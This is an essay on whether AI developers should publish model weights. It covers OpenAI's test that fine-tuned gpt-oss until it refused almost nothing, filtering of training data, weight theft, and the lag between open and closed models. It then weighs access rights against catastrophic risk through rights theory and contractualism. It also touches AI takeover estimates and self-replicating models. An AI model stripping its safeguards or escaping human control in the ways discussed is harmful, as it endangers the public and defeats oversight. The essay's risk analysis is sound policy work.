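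OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Playing that attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing, and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

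The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did about as well as o3 on average on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a leading DeepSeek model with web access. The extra training barely improved its hacking. Neither it nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

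OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model had not reached the High threshold. OpenAI therefore had good reason to publish the model even though people could remove its safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and the training data was small, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. They also warned that if progress continued at the same pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold. The result isn't evidence that the much stronger open models of late 2026 are safe, but developers could test those the same way.

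### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering that material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences that developers add later. "Unlearning," which tries to make a trained model forget, has done much worse and tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

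How thoroughly a developer filters probably matters. OpenAI cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, and the model did as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model without that cut. Even thorough filtering doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later. Filtering may also remove useful knowledge. Tse and colleagues report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, but a virologist's work is closely related to what the filter removes.

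Filtering is less promising as a safeguard against hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software already has much of the skill needed to attack it. Customers want models that can code, so developers are unlikely to filter that ability out.

### Taking the weights back

The third premise needs little defence. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person can still get a copy from anyone who saved one.

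Withheld weights can still be stolen. A thief could then strip the model's safeguards, and closed models are on average more capable than open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer that withholds a model because it could kill millions therefore needs security that matches that danger. If its security is poor, withholding may only change who gets the model first, and a government or criminal group that steals it is unlikely to warn the people who need to prepare.

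### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues draw on that work in their framework.

OpenAI applied the idea to gpt-oss. On most biology tests, at least one open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The comparison probably overstated the danger that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues gave the other models no special training.

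The baseline has since risen considerably. Publishing a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would have been alarming in August 2025, but it adds much less risk now that anyone can download GLM-5.3. The same reasoning makes each release easier to justify than the one before. If each of ten releases raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a tenth, each increase would look small, but the chance would end up 2.6 times as high. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, would eventually stop this process, whatever others had already published.

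The result also depends on whether the baseline includes closed models. Publishing a model adds a lot of risk if safeguards on an equally capable closed model keep attackers from using its dangerous abilities, but much less if those safeguards are easy to beat. Oddly, a company that neglects the safeguards on its hosted model therefore makes everyone else's open releases look safer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

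The best open-weight models are Chinese, and by most measures they are three to seven months behind the best closed models that the public can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

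These lags are not unusually short. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, estimated a lag of about four months from the length of the tasks models can complete. However, general scores may overstate the abilities of some open models. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that new tests by the company Artificial Analysis suggested Chinese open models were weaker than earlier estimates had implied.

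The lag in hacking seems to be longer. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, based on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The difference is larger on the hardest tasks. According to TechInformed, the British and American agencies gave Kimi K3 41 tasks involving flaws in a part of the Chrome browser, and it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

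AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different. Companies also have unreleased models, and the best open-weight models probably trail those by more than any of these figures.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

If similar weights will appear within months anyway, withholding a model delays the danger only by those months. A developer whose model is well ahead of every downloadable model can delay the danger until somebody catches up, but withholding a model that is no better than one already available for download achieves almost nothing.

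The case for withholding weights is harder to make for a country that acts alone. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. American open models are about three months behind Chinese ones, so a ban on publishing them would have withheld little that people couldn't already download from China. A ban would have had more effect if the owners of the leading American closed models had wanted to publish them, but they show little sign of wanting to.

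Developers' decisions also affect each other. Under DeepSeek's new rules, for example, if Moonshot publishes a dangerous model first, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one without documenting a margin of safety. The rule is reasonable for DeepSeek, since its model would add little risk, but it lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the others.

Restraint achieves more when several developers practise it regularly. If every developer waited four months before publishing a dangerous model, attackers' tools would always be four months older than they would otherwise be, giving defenders a lasting advantage. The Concordia AI and Zhipu framework is a step towards shared rules. It recommends suspending a release if the model crosses certain "red lines" and setting stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones. Tse and colleagues say that Zhipu let security partners evaluate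 GLM-5.3 before publishing it, but Anthropic's test results suggest that this precaution did little to strengthen the model's safeguards.

### What defenders can do with a delay

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. GLM-5.3, which has similar kinds of abilities, came out about four months later.

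This is a real example of a useful delay, though the figure comes from the company that chose to limit access. It counts weaknesses that defenders found, but users aren't protected until someone repairs those weaknesses and they install the repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed why installation matters. GLM-5.3 could reliably and cheaply use a browser maker's published repairs to work out how to attack users who hadn't received them yet. So a four-month delay helps a company that updates its software within days, but does little for a hospital that updates once a year.

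A delay of a few months helps less in biology. Governments need much longer than that to stockpile vaccines or to make every supplier of synthetic DNA check its orders, and they may not start until they see a reason to. A short delay would help if it covered the last few months before such measures took effect. Otherwise, a developer would have to withhold the weights for years and would need other developers to do the same.

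Whether a delay is worth its drawbacks depends on what defenders do with the time, so a developer or government that asks for one should be able to say what will be safer when it ends.

### The case against precaution

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if they have good evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. The essay points out that experts disagreed widely about AI's risks, and that in August 2025 the best models gave criminals "only negligible advantages."

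That judgement is out of date for hacking but harder to dismiss for biology. Models score well on biology tests, but it is less clear how much they would help someone in a real laboratory.

The essay's best argument against the fourth premise is that developers are not the only people who can prevent an attack. Screening DNA orders and repairing software flaws can stop attackers no matter which model they use, and neither measure deprives anyone of a model. But these measures are an alternative to withholding the weights only if they are in place when the model is released.

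AI Frontiers also says that a government may reasonably restrict a technology that has no plausible lawful use. No general-purpose model would meet that condition, because even one that could help start an epidemic would also have lawful uses. The test of unacceptable risk is more useful, since a particular model could fail it. The essay would also allow a requirement for independent testing before release, if necessary. A supporter of withholding could accept both the risk test and the testing requirement, and would then disagree with AI Frontiers mainly about how strong the evidence has to be.

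Besides supporting safety research, open weights let defenders run a model on their own systems during an attack without depending on a provider. Fasano and colleagues accept that even GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Giving the model to selected organisations first provides some of these benefits with less danger, but it leaves out defenders nobody thought to select, such as an IT technician at a small hospital in a poor country. Publishing the weights helps both that technician and the people attacking the hospital, so the technician benefits overall only if the hospital can repair its systems before the attackers get in.

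### Concentration of power

Keeping the strongest models in a few hands could cause a catastrophe of its own. Dependence on a handful of companies, which AI Frontiers calls "digital feudalism," would be expensive and unfair, but people could probably recover from it. The forum essay mentions a worse possibility, that a group could use AI to carry out a coup.

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a few people who controlled those systems might not need to persuade anyone. The resulting regime could be as hard to reverse as the release of a model. Someone who supports withholding weights because of a small chance of irreversible disaster also has to take this danger seriously, so appealing to precaution can't settle the question.

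It is less clear that open weights would prevent a coup. They help outsiders see what AI can do, which may lead the public to demand safeguards earlier. But plotters inside a leading company or government would have newer models and far more computing power than people running downloaded models. Plotters elsewhere could use the open weights too.

The danger of a coup is probably greatest when a company keeps a powerful model to itself. If thousands of organisations can use the same model through a hosted service, the company's staff have less of an advantage over everyone else. Outside inspection of how companies use their models internally would also help. People who fear a coup therefore have more reason to object to secret models than to hosted models with private weights.

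The risks of releasing a model's weights and of withholding them are hard to compare because they aren't equally easy to test. OpenAI could measure how well gpt-oss answered questions about pathogens, but it couldn't measure whether withholding the model would make a coup more likely. Officials may be tempted to ignore the risk of a coup simply because nobody has a number for it.

### Accepting deaths to reduce a larger risk

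*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. It still concludes that publishing them would probably do more good than harm, because they could reduce the chance of a larger disaster.

The estimate assumes that closed models would have good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. The essay estimates that open models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate's higher figure requires either a larger increase or a deadlier disease. The essay calls the estimate very uncertain, partly because nobody knows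 how many moderately competent people want to cause such a pandemic.

If nothing else mattered, the essay would oppose publishing these models. It values the lives lost at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and doubts that open weights would add that much economic benefit over hosted access. On the same figures, delaying the first such release by four months would save about 33,000 lives on average, even if defenders did nothing with the time.

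But the essay estimates a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover, and an average death toll from takeover and other AI dangers of perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights could reduce this toll by letting more researchers study how to keep AI under control and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. To make up for 100,000 deaths, a year of open releases would only have to reduce the toll by one part in 16,000.

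This calculation makes the essay's conclusion look stronger than it is. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of a takeover, and open weights could just as easily increase it. The essay acknowledges that they might help outside researchers build more capable AI sooner. If that increased the death toll from a takeover by one part in 16,000, publishing the models would cause twice as many deaths as the direct estimate suggests. The argument therefore depends on the judgement that open weights reduce the risk overall, which the essay doesn't try to prove in full.

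Researchers may also be able to get the same benefit with less risk. A commenter on the essay said that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models for research and keep the most dangerous ones private. The essay says open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave outside researchers better access to their closed models. It also says the deaths wouldn't be worth accepting if governments and companies could be expected to handle future risks well.

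The essay stops short of campaigning for these releases, which it describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. It says that a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively, and that developers should at least filter out virology data and support better checks on DNA orders. But it advises people who worry most about an AI takeover not to campaign against the releases.

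The essay's conclusion changes for more capable models. It predicts that open weights will do more harm than good once a model can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy itself and survive without human help. It says the same is probably true of models that can greatly speed up research into new biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since the essay appeared in 2025, so anyone who cites it in favour of releasing a new model's weights first has to show that the model is below those thresholds.

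## How to weigh an access right against catastrophic risk

Suppose everyone has a pro tanto right to the weights of AI models, including dangerous ones. Tasioulas's account implies that danger to others can prevent such a right from existing, but someone who rejects that account still has to decide how much the right weighs. That would be easy if publishing a model were certain to kill millions of people, but the danger is usually a small chance of a very large number of deaths, and theories of rights disagree about how to count such a risk.

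### What can override a right

Dworkin treats rights as trumps that defeat collective goals and majority preferences, so a government that respected a right to model weights couldn't ban a model merely because most voters dislike AI. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) contrasts trumps with pro tanto rights, which can be outweighed. The two views are compatible if a right completely defeats some kinds of reasons but has to be weighed against others. A right to model weights would have to be weighed against saving lives, because the people in danger have rights too.

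Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which limit what you may do to people whatever your goals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights," which treats respect for rights as a goal. That view would let you violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations, which a side constraint forbids. But even Nozick allowed that infringing a right may be permissible to avert "catastrophic moral horror," and a pandemic that killed ten million people would presumably qualify.

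Threshold deontology, which the philosopher Tyler Cook calls moderate deontology, allows such exceptions because its constraints hold only until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough. Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. If it is a thousand lives, you must let 999 people die to respect a right that you could override if one more life were at stake. A vague threshold avoids this problem, and the threshold for a right to download software should be fairly low anyway. It is harder to say how the threshold applies to risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ten million deaths could count as ten million deaths, as a thousand deaths (the average outcome), or as nothing, because the deaths probably won't happen.

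A starving man who eats your pie infringes your right without violating it, because he acts permissibly. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) argues that an infringement is permissible only if it does enough good for someone else, and the worse it is for the person who has the claim, the more good it must do. Most people who can't download a model can use a hosted one, so their claim to the weights is weak. Someone who will die because no host serves their country has a much stronger claim. Thomson also thinks that small benefits to many people can't together justify an infringement. At least one person's benefit must be large enough by itself. A state could therefore infringe a user's weak claim to save one life, but not a strong claim to spare a billion people some inconvenience. Thomson admits that this condition is very demanding, since it also forbids killing one person to save billions.

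### Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

If people have a right not to be endangered by others, publishing a dangerous model might infringe the rights of everyone on Earth. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Nobody is harmed, but the man still seems to have violated the stranger's rights, and a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop him.

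A right against any risk of harm would forbid driving and most of ordinary life. Even making toast carries a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Holm calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* and examines two solutions. The right might cover only risks above some threshold, or it might cover all risks but allow people to impose them if they compensate the victims.

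Smith gives two counterexamples to the threshold. In the first, the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of them loaded. The risk falls to about 1 in 600,000, but his behaviour still seems outrageous. In the second, a polluter can dump a chemical in a pond, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming one neighbour, or in a river, where each of a million people faces a 1 in a million chance of harm. With a threshold between those figures, only dumping in the pond would infringe anyone's rights, even though dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

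Like the river, publishing weights spreads a risk so thinly that no individual has much to complain about. But unlike the river's, its risks to individuals are not independent. The river will probably harm one or two people, whereas a release will probably harm nobody but could kill millions at once.

The philosopher David McCarthy would drop the threshold and say that every risk infringes a right, though a good enough reason can justify the infringement. This handles the river case well but makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes your neighbour's rights, wanting toast is enough to override them. Smith's own solution is to consider how normal the harm would be as well as how probable. A loaded revolver can fire without anything going wrong, whereas a toaster would kill a neighbour only if something did. By this standard, a developer can't excuse a release just by showing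 that the chance of disaster is small. If millions of people download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, it would be quite normal for one of them to misuse it.

John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can itself be a harm. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe explains that Oberdiek builds on Raz's idea that people need enough options to plan their own lives. If somebody hides traps in a wood, you have fewer safe walks even if you never step on a trap. A reviewer for the law site Jotwell isn't convinced that this explains how risk reduces autonomy. The account is especially weak for small risks, since an extra 1 in 8 million chance of death leaves your options almost unchanged.

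Thomson doubts that people have a right against risk at all. Playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong because it exposes them to great danger for no good reason, and mentioning a right adds nothing to that explanation. Thomson also describes a man who clears his land by throwing a log onto the highway. The log is unlikely to injure anyone, but the law still forbids throwing it, partly because the highway would become much more dangerous if everyone could dump logs there. This is a good reason for a general rule about publishing dangerous models, even if each release alone would probably do no harm.

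### Withholding help and exposing people to danger

A developer that publishes its model's weights may save some people's lives, but others may die because of misuse. Many philosophers think it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them, which would favour keeping the weights private if as many people would die either way.

Thomson argues for a strong version of this view with the case of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy young man for his organs. Suppose that one patient, Alfred, has a claim to be saved. On Thomson's way of measuring claims, Alfred's claim would be as strong as the young man's claim not to be killed, because each would lose his life if his claim weren't met. The surgeon could then toss a coin to decide whether to operate. Since the surgeon obviously mustn't do that, Thomson concludes that nobody has a claim to be saved. Refusing to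 save someone can still be monstrous, for example if you have a life preserver and won't throw it to a drowning child.

If that is right, a developer who withholds a life-saving model could be acting very badly without infringing anyone's rights. A defender of the right to weights could reply that people do have claims to be saved, but weaker ones than their claims not to be killed. The surgeon then could not toss a coin, because helping would still matter less than not harming.

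But publishing a model differs from killing the young man, because a murderer would still have to download the model and decide to use it. Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, points out that we don't normally prohibit an activity just because it makes it easier for someone to choose to do wrong. Shops sell kitchen knives, for instance. A developer whose own tests show that a model could help a novice start an epidemic is more responsible for the result than a knife shop is for a stabbing, because the danger is foreseeable and enormous, but it is less responsible than the murderer. So the difference between harming and failing to help gives a developer some extra reason to withhold the model, but less than the surgeon's case suggests.

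A state that bans a release stops a willing developer from helping people, which goes further than failing to help them itself. Huemer calls this "preventing the prevention of a death" and considers it about as serious as killing. A state's duty to protect its citizens does not make such interference easier to justify. Huemer argues in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* that a lifeguard may have to jump into dangerous water to save a swimmer, but may not force bystanders to jump in. On this view, a developer could be wrong to publish a model and the state could still be wrong to stop the developer.

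But the ban also stops the developer from endangering other people, just as a bystander does by knocking the revolver out of the roulette player's hand. If a release is dangerous enough to wrong the people it puts at risk, the state may prevent it for the same reason the bystander may step in. The people who would have benefited then lose help that the developer could have given only by wronging somebody else. If the release isn't that dangerous, Huemer's objection to the ban stands.

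### What you could justify to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers another way to compare these losses. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find those principles, you compare individual objections without adding them together. A thousand headaches never outweigh a death, because nobody with a headache has an objection as strong as the dying person's.

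Contractualists disagree about what a person's objection is when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualism favours the action that satisfies the strongest individual claim, measured by what each person can expect to gain or lose beforehand, as *On Ex Ante Contractualism* explains. Johann Frick defends this version in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), whose subtitle refers to counting the numbers "without aggregating." Ex post contractualism bases objections on how people actually fare, so somebody who dies has an objection to their death, however unlikely it was.

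If a disease will kill one person in a thousand, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one person in a million, vaccinating everyone in a country of 50 million would save 50,000 people and kill 50. Ex ante, nobody has a reason to object, because the vaccine improves everybody's prospects. But ex post, 50 people will die, most of whom would never have caught the disease. A view that gave each of those deaths full weight and ignored the deaths prevented would forbid most medicine. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends ex post contractualism as a viable view but accepts that its defenders have to explain why it doesn't forbid valuable activities like vaccination.

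### One release with three levels of danger

In an invented example, publishing a model would save 3,000 lives over the next year among 30 million people whom no hosted service reaches, giving each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of being saved. It would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. That averages out to 1,000 deaths, or an added risk of about 1 in 8 million for each person in the world.

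The table shows what happens if the disaster becomes more likely or deadlier. Choosing by "expected value" here means choosing the option with fewer deaths on average.

| The disaster | Expected deaths | Added risk for each person | Expected value | Ex ante contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | Publish | Publish |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | Withhold | Publish |
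| 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Withhold | Withhold |

With the original figures, both methods favour publishing. On average, the release prevents 2,000 more deaths than it causes, and each unserved person gains about 800 times as much as anyone else loses.

If the chance of disaster rises to 1 in 1,000, the release kills 7,000 more people than it saves on average. Ex ante contractualism still favours publishing, because an unserved person gains about 80 times as much as anyone else loses. It thus gives priority to saving the people most at risk over saving the greater number, two aims that John (2014) describes as in tension in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*.

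If the disaster would kill everyone, the 30 million people gain nothing overall, because the release adds as much danger to their lives as it removes. Everyone else faces a new 1 in 10,000 chance of death with no benefit to offset it, so both methods then favour withholding the model.

The methods disagree more than the table suggests. For a disaster that kills 10 million, expected value favours withholding once the chance of disaster passes 3 in 10,000. Ex ante contractualism favours release until the chance reaches 4%, when an unserved person's net gain equals each served person's loss. At that point, release would cause 400,000 deaths on average to prevent 3,000. It is hard to believe that a developer should publish a model at that level of risk, even out of special concern for people with no other access.

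The two methods disagree mostly because the benefit is concentrated in a small group. If everyone in the world had an equal chance of being among the 3,000 people saved, that chance would be about 1 in 2.7 million, and the two methods would agree. So if the main benefit of a release is general scientific progress, even ex ante contractualism would favor withholding the weights once expected deaths exceeded expected lives saved.

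An ex post view focuses on the people who actually die. If the developer withholds the model, 3,000 people whom it would have saved will almost certainly die. If the developer publishes it, there will probably be no disaster. But if there is one, each of its 10 million victims can object to losing their life, even though their risk beforehand was only 1 in 8 million. It is hard to compare a near-certain death with an unlikely one. A contractualist who discounts deaths in a disaster by the probability that one happens would publish in all three cases, since someone almost certainly dies if the developer withholds. A contractualist who gives a victim's death full weight would find equally strong objections on both sides, and might break the tie by counting deaths. Multiplying those numbers by their probabilities would then lead back to expected value.

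The ex post view is more useful on compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of a risky but beneficial practice are owed anything, although compensation is often part of what makes such practices acceptable. A promise of compensation does much less to justify releasing a dangerous model than to justify driving. Car insurers can pay for road injuries, but nobody could pay for ten million deaths, even at a million dollars each, and many of the victims' heirs might be dead too.

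The 1 in 10,000 figure may reflect only the developer's ignorance. Someone who would use the weights to start an epidemic may already exist and have decided to do it, in which case the real chance of an attempt would be close to one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that people's objections should be weaker when the objective risk is low, but not when the risk only looks low because of this kind of ignorance. This seems right at least when the developer could easily have found out more, because a company shouldn't be able to weaken the victims' complaint by declining to test its model.

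### Testing the method on guns

Huemer's argument for a right to own a gun raises many of the same issues. He claims only a pro tanto right, which rests mainly on the right of self-defence. In his central example, a killer breaks into a house and the victim reaches for a gun, but someone else in the house grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer thinks the person who took the gun did something almost as bad as murder, and that a gun ban does the same to everyone who would have used a gun to survive an attack. Since it is wrong to murder one person even to prevent several killings, he concludes that a ban would have to prevent many times as many deaths as it contributes to before it could be justified.

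Applied to the model, this rule gives the same answers as ex ante contractualism. A ban on publishing would lead to 3,000 deaths. If it prevented 1,000 deaths on average, it would be wrong on any view. If it prevented 10,000, expected value would support it, but Huemer's rule probably wouldn't, because 10,000 is only about three times 3,000. If it prevented 800,000, more than 260 times 3,000, it would presumably be justified, since Huemer doesn't treat rights as absolute and would even frame an innocent person to prevent a third world war.

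McMahan, in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, replies that self-defence matters because it keeps people safe. Unarmed prisoners live among violent people, but each is safer with armed guards than if every prisoner had a gun, so disarming them doesn't violate their rights. By the same reasoning, a gun ban that makes people safer respects the interest that the right of self-defence protects. Huemer answers that a ban can make people safer on average without making each person safer. A woman with a violent and much stronger ex-husband may be in more danger if neither of them can buy a gun.

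Crummett and Swenson, in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, accept Huemer's answer but think the argument fails anyway, because the government doesn't know whom the ban will harm. In a case they borrow from Caspar Hare, six people are locked in suitcases, five on a trolley track and one on a footbridge above it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge will stop a runaway trolley. This raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, so anyone who cared about each of them would push. A gun ban could be justified in the same way if, as far as the government can tell, it improves each person's chances.

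In a case from Huemer that points the other way, a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot by framing whoever owns a certain car, without knowing who that is. Every resident is more likely to be hurt in the riot than to be the car's owner, but framing the owner still seems wrong. Ignorance seems to excuse pushing the suitcase but not framing the owner, perhaps because framing the owner corrupts a trial.

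This dispute matters less for the dangerous model than for guns, because the government knows which people a ban would hurt, namely the 30 million whom no host serves. If the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people, a ban would spare each person in this group a 1 in 800,000 risk of being killed but deprive them of a 1 in 10,000 chance of being saved. The government couldn't honestly tell them that it was making them safer. Crummett and Swenson say that a gun ban should make every feasible exception for people in special danger. Similarly, a government that banned the weights would have to look for another way to help this group.

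Model weights also differ from guns in who gets them and how much damage one user can do. Huemer argues that ordinary gun owners are not much of a threat, citing 1988 figures from large American counties in which over 89% of adult murderers already had criminal records. A shop can check a customer's record before selling a gun, but nobody can check everyone who copies a file. A single user of a sufficiently dangerous model could also kill more people than all the gun owners in those counties combined.

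People who defend a right to guns usually don't extend it to the deadliest weapons. Hugh LaFollette observes in *Controlling Guns* that most people would rather risk an oppressive government than let everyone own a howitzer or a tactical nuclear weapon. Under the test in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Weapon Control*, a weapon passes if somebody could use it purely defensively. A powerful hacking model would pass, since a hospital could use it to find flaws in its own software. But the test covers only what one responsible owner could do, not what happens when everyone has a copy. A person can consistently accept the right to a pistol that Huemer defends and reject a right to the weights of a dangerous model.

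### When nobody knows the odds

No developer has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular release will cause a disaster. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the Bayesian ideal of rationality, under which every statement about the world should have a definite probability. Assigning a probability lets a developer calculate an answer, but it doesn't make the answer trustworthy. If one careful evaluator puts the chance of a disaster killing 10 million people at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, an expected-value calculation would lead the first to withhold the model and the second to publish it.

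Deciding who bears the burden of proof may not settle whether to restrict a dangerous model. Huemer thinks the evidence about gun control is inconclusive, and that a government therefore shouldn't ban guns, because there is a presumption against infringing rights. The same rule would mean publishing a model whenever the evidence was unclear. But Huemer applies the presumption when the harms and benefits are unknown and "plausibly of comparable magnitude." With a dangerous model, a mistaken ban might cause thousands of deaths and a mistaken release might cause millions. And if strangers have a right not to be put in serious danger, a release may infringe rights too, so the presumption doesn't clearly favour either side.

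Often this argument doesn't have to be settled on current evidence, because somebody can gather more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is very dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10 million people. Otherwise the chance is only 1 in 100,000. Publishing at once would save 3,000 lives in the first year but cause about 10,000 deaths on average. Never publishing would save nobody. If a three-month test could reveal which figure was correct, the developer could publish the model if it was fairly safe and withhold it if it wasn't. The delay would mean saving up to 750 fewer people, but on average testing first would still save about 1,900 more lives than the model would take. So a right to weights is compatible with a short delay for testing, but the right would count against a developer or government that used uncertainty as an excuse and never ran the test.

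The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" gives a general reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a dangerous technology. It holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it greatly changes how it governs itself. The present world has little capacity to prevent crimes, little global governance, and people with a wide range of motives, including a few who would like to destroy the world. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, recounts Bostrom's thought experiment in which individuals can easily make nuclear weapons, and governments might respond by trying to ban nuclear research, or even glass, metal and sources of electric current.

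If the hypothesis is true, publishing the wrong model could bring such a world about. To control the model afterwards, a government would have to watch what people did on their own computers, whereas keeping the weights private requires watching only a few developers. Someone who cares about privacy therefore has a reason to support restrictions before a release.

The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't show that any particular model poses a catastrophic risk. A comment on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes Bostrom as saying that the reason for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. The same should apply to the case for banning a model. Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and worries about relying too much on governance, which could fail or become oppressive.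 These doubts don't refute the hypothesis, but they add to what a government has to show before using it to justify a broad ban.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A government that weighed rights by expected value and took every possible catastrophe seriously could override any right by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. On average, an activity that saves one life but has more than a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone causes more deaths than it prevents. Nobody could prove that selling a chemistry textbook carries a smaller risk than that.

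One reply, which also applies to Druzin and colleagues' argument, is that a ban has some tiny chance of causing a disaster too. When there is no evidence for either danger, neither gives a government a reason to act. Thomson describes a neurotic who shudders at the thought that a very thin baby could have been under the doormat he just stepped on, and contrasts him with someone who shudders reasonably after nearly causing harm. Unlike the neurotic, a developer has reason to worry if its tests show that a model can guide novices through producing a pathogen.

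Oberdiek's account of risk supports a similar distinction. According to Jotwell, Oberdiek thinks that we must describe the risks we impose in a way we can justify to others, and that the description should depend on the evidence. On this view, a developer can't call a release safe just because it hasn't looked for dangers, and a regulator can't call it a threat to humanity just because nobody has ruled that out.

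Another reply is to ignore any chance of disaster below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million. People do something like this every day, and it would protect the textbook. But if developers made 10,000 releases, each with a chance just below the cutoff, the total chance of disaster would be about 1%. A cutoff for AI models would therefore have to apply to the combined risk of all releases, just as the town that forbids its residents to dump logs on the highway judges the practice as a whole.

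Ex ante contractualism is less vulnerable to the problem because it does not multiply each person's risk by the size of the population. In the example with 30 million unserved people, it would allow the release if the chance of killing everyone was below 1 in 20,000, whereas expected value would forbid it above about 1 in 2.7 million. The stricter limit seems overcautious if the probability is a guess, but the looser one seems reckless if the probability is well supported, because it allows up to 400,000 expected deaths to save 3,000 people. A government should therefore consider the quality of its evidence, as well as the estimated probability, when deciding how far to move towards the stricter limit.

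### People who don't exist yet

A disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from being born. If 800 billion more people would otherwise have lived, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 million future lives, a hundred times the expected deaths among people alive now. Someone who counts future lives equally with present ones would hardly ever accept a measurable risk of extinction to protect an access right.

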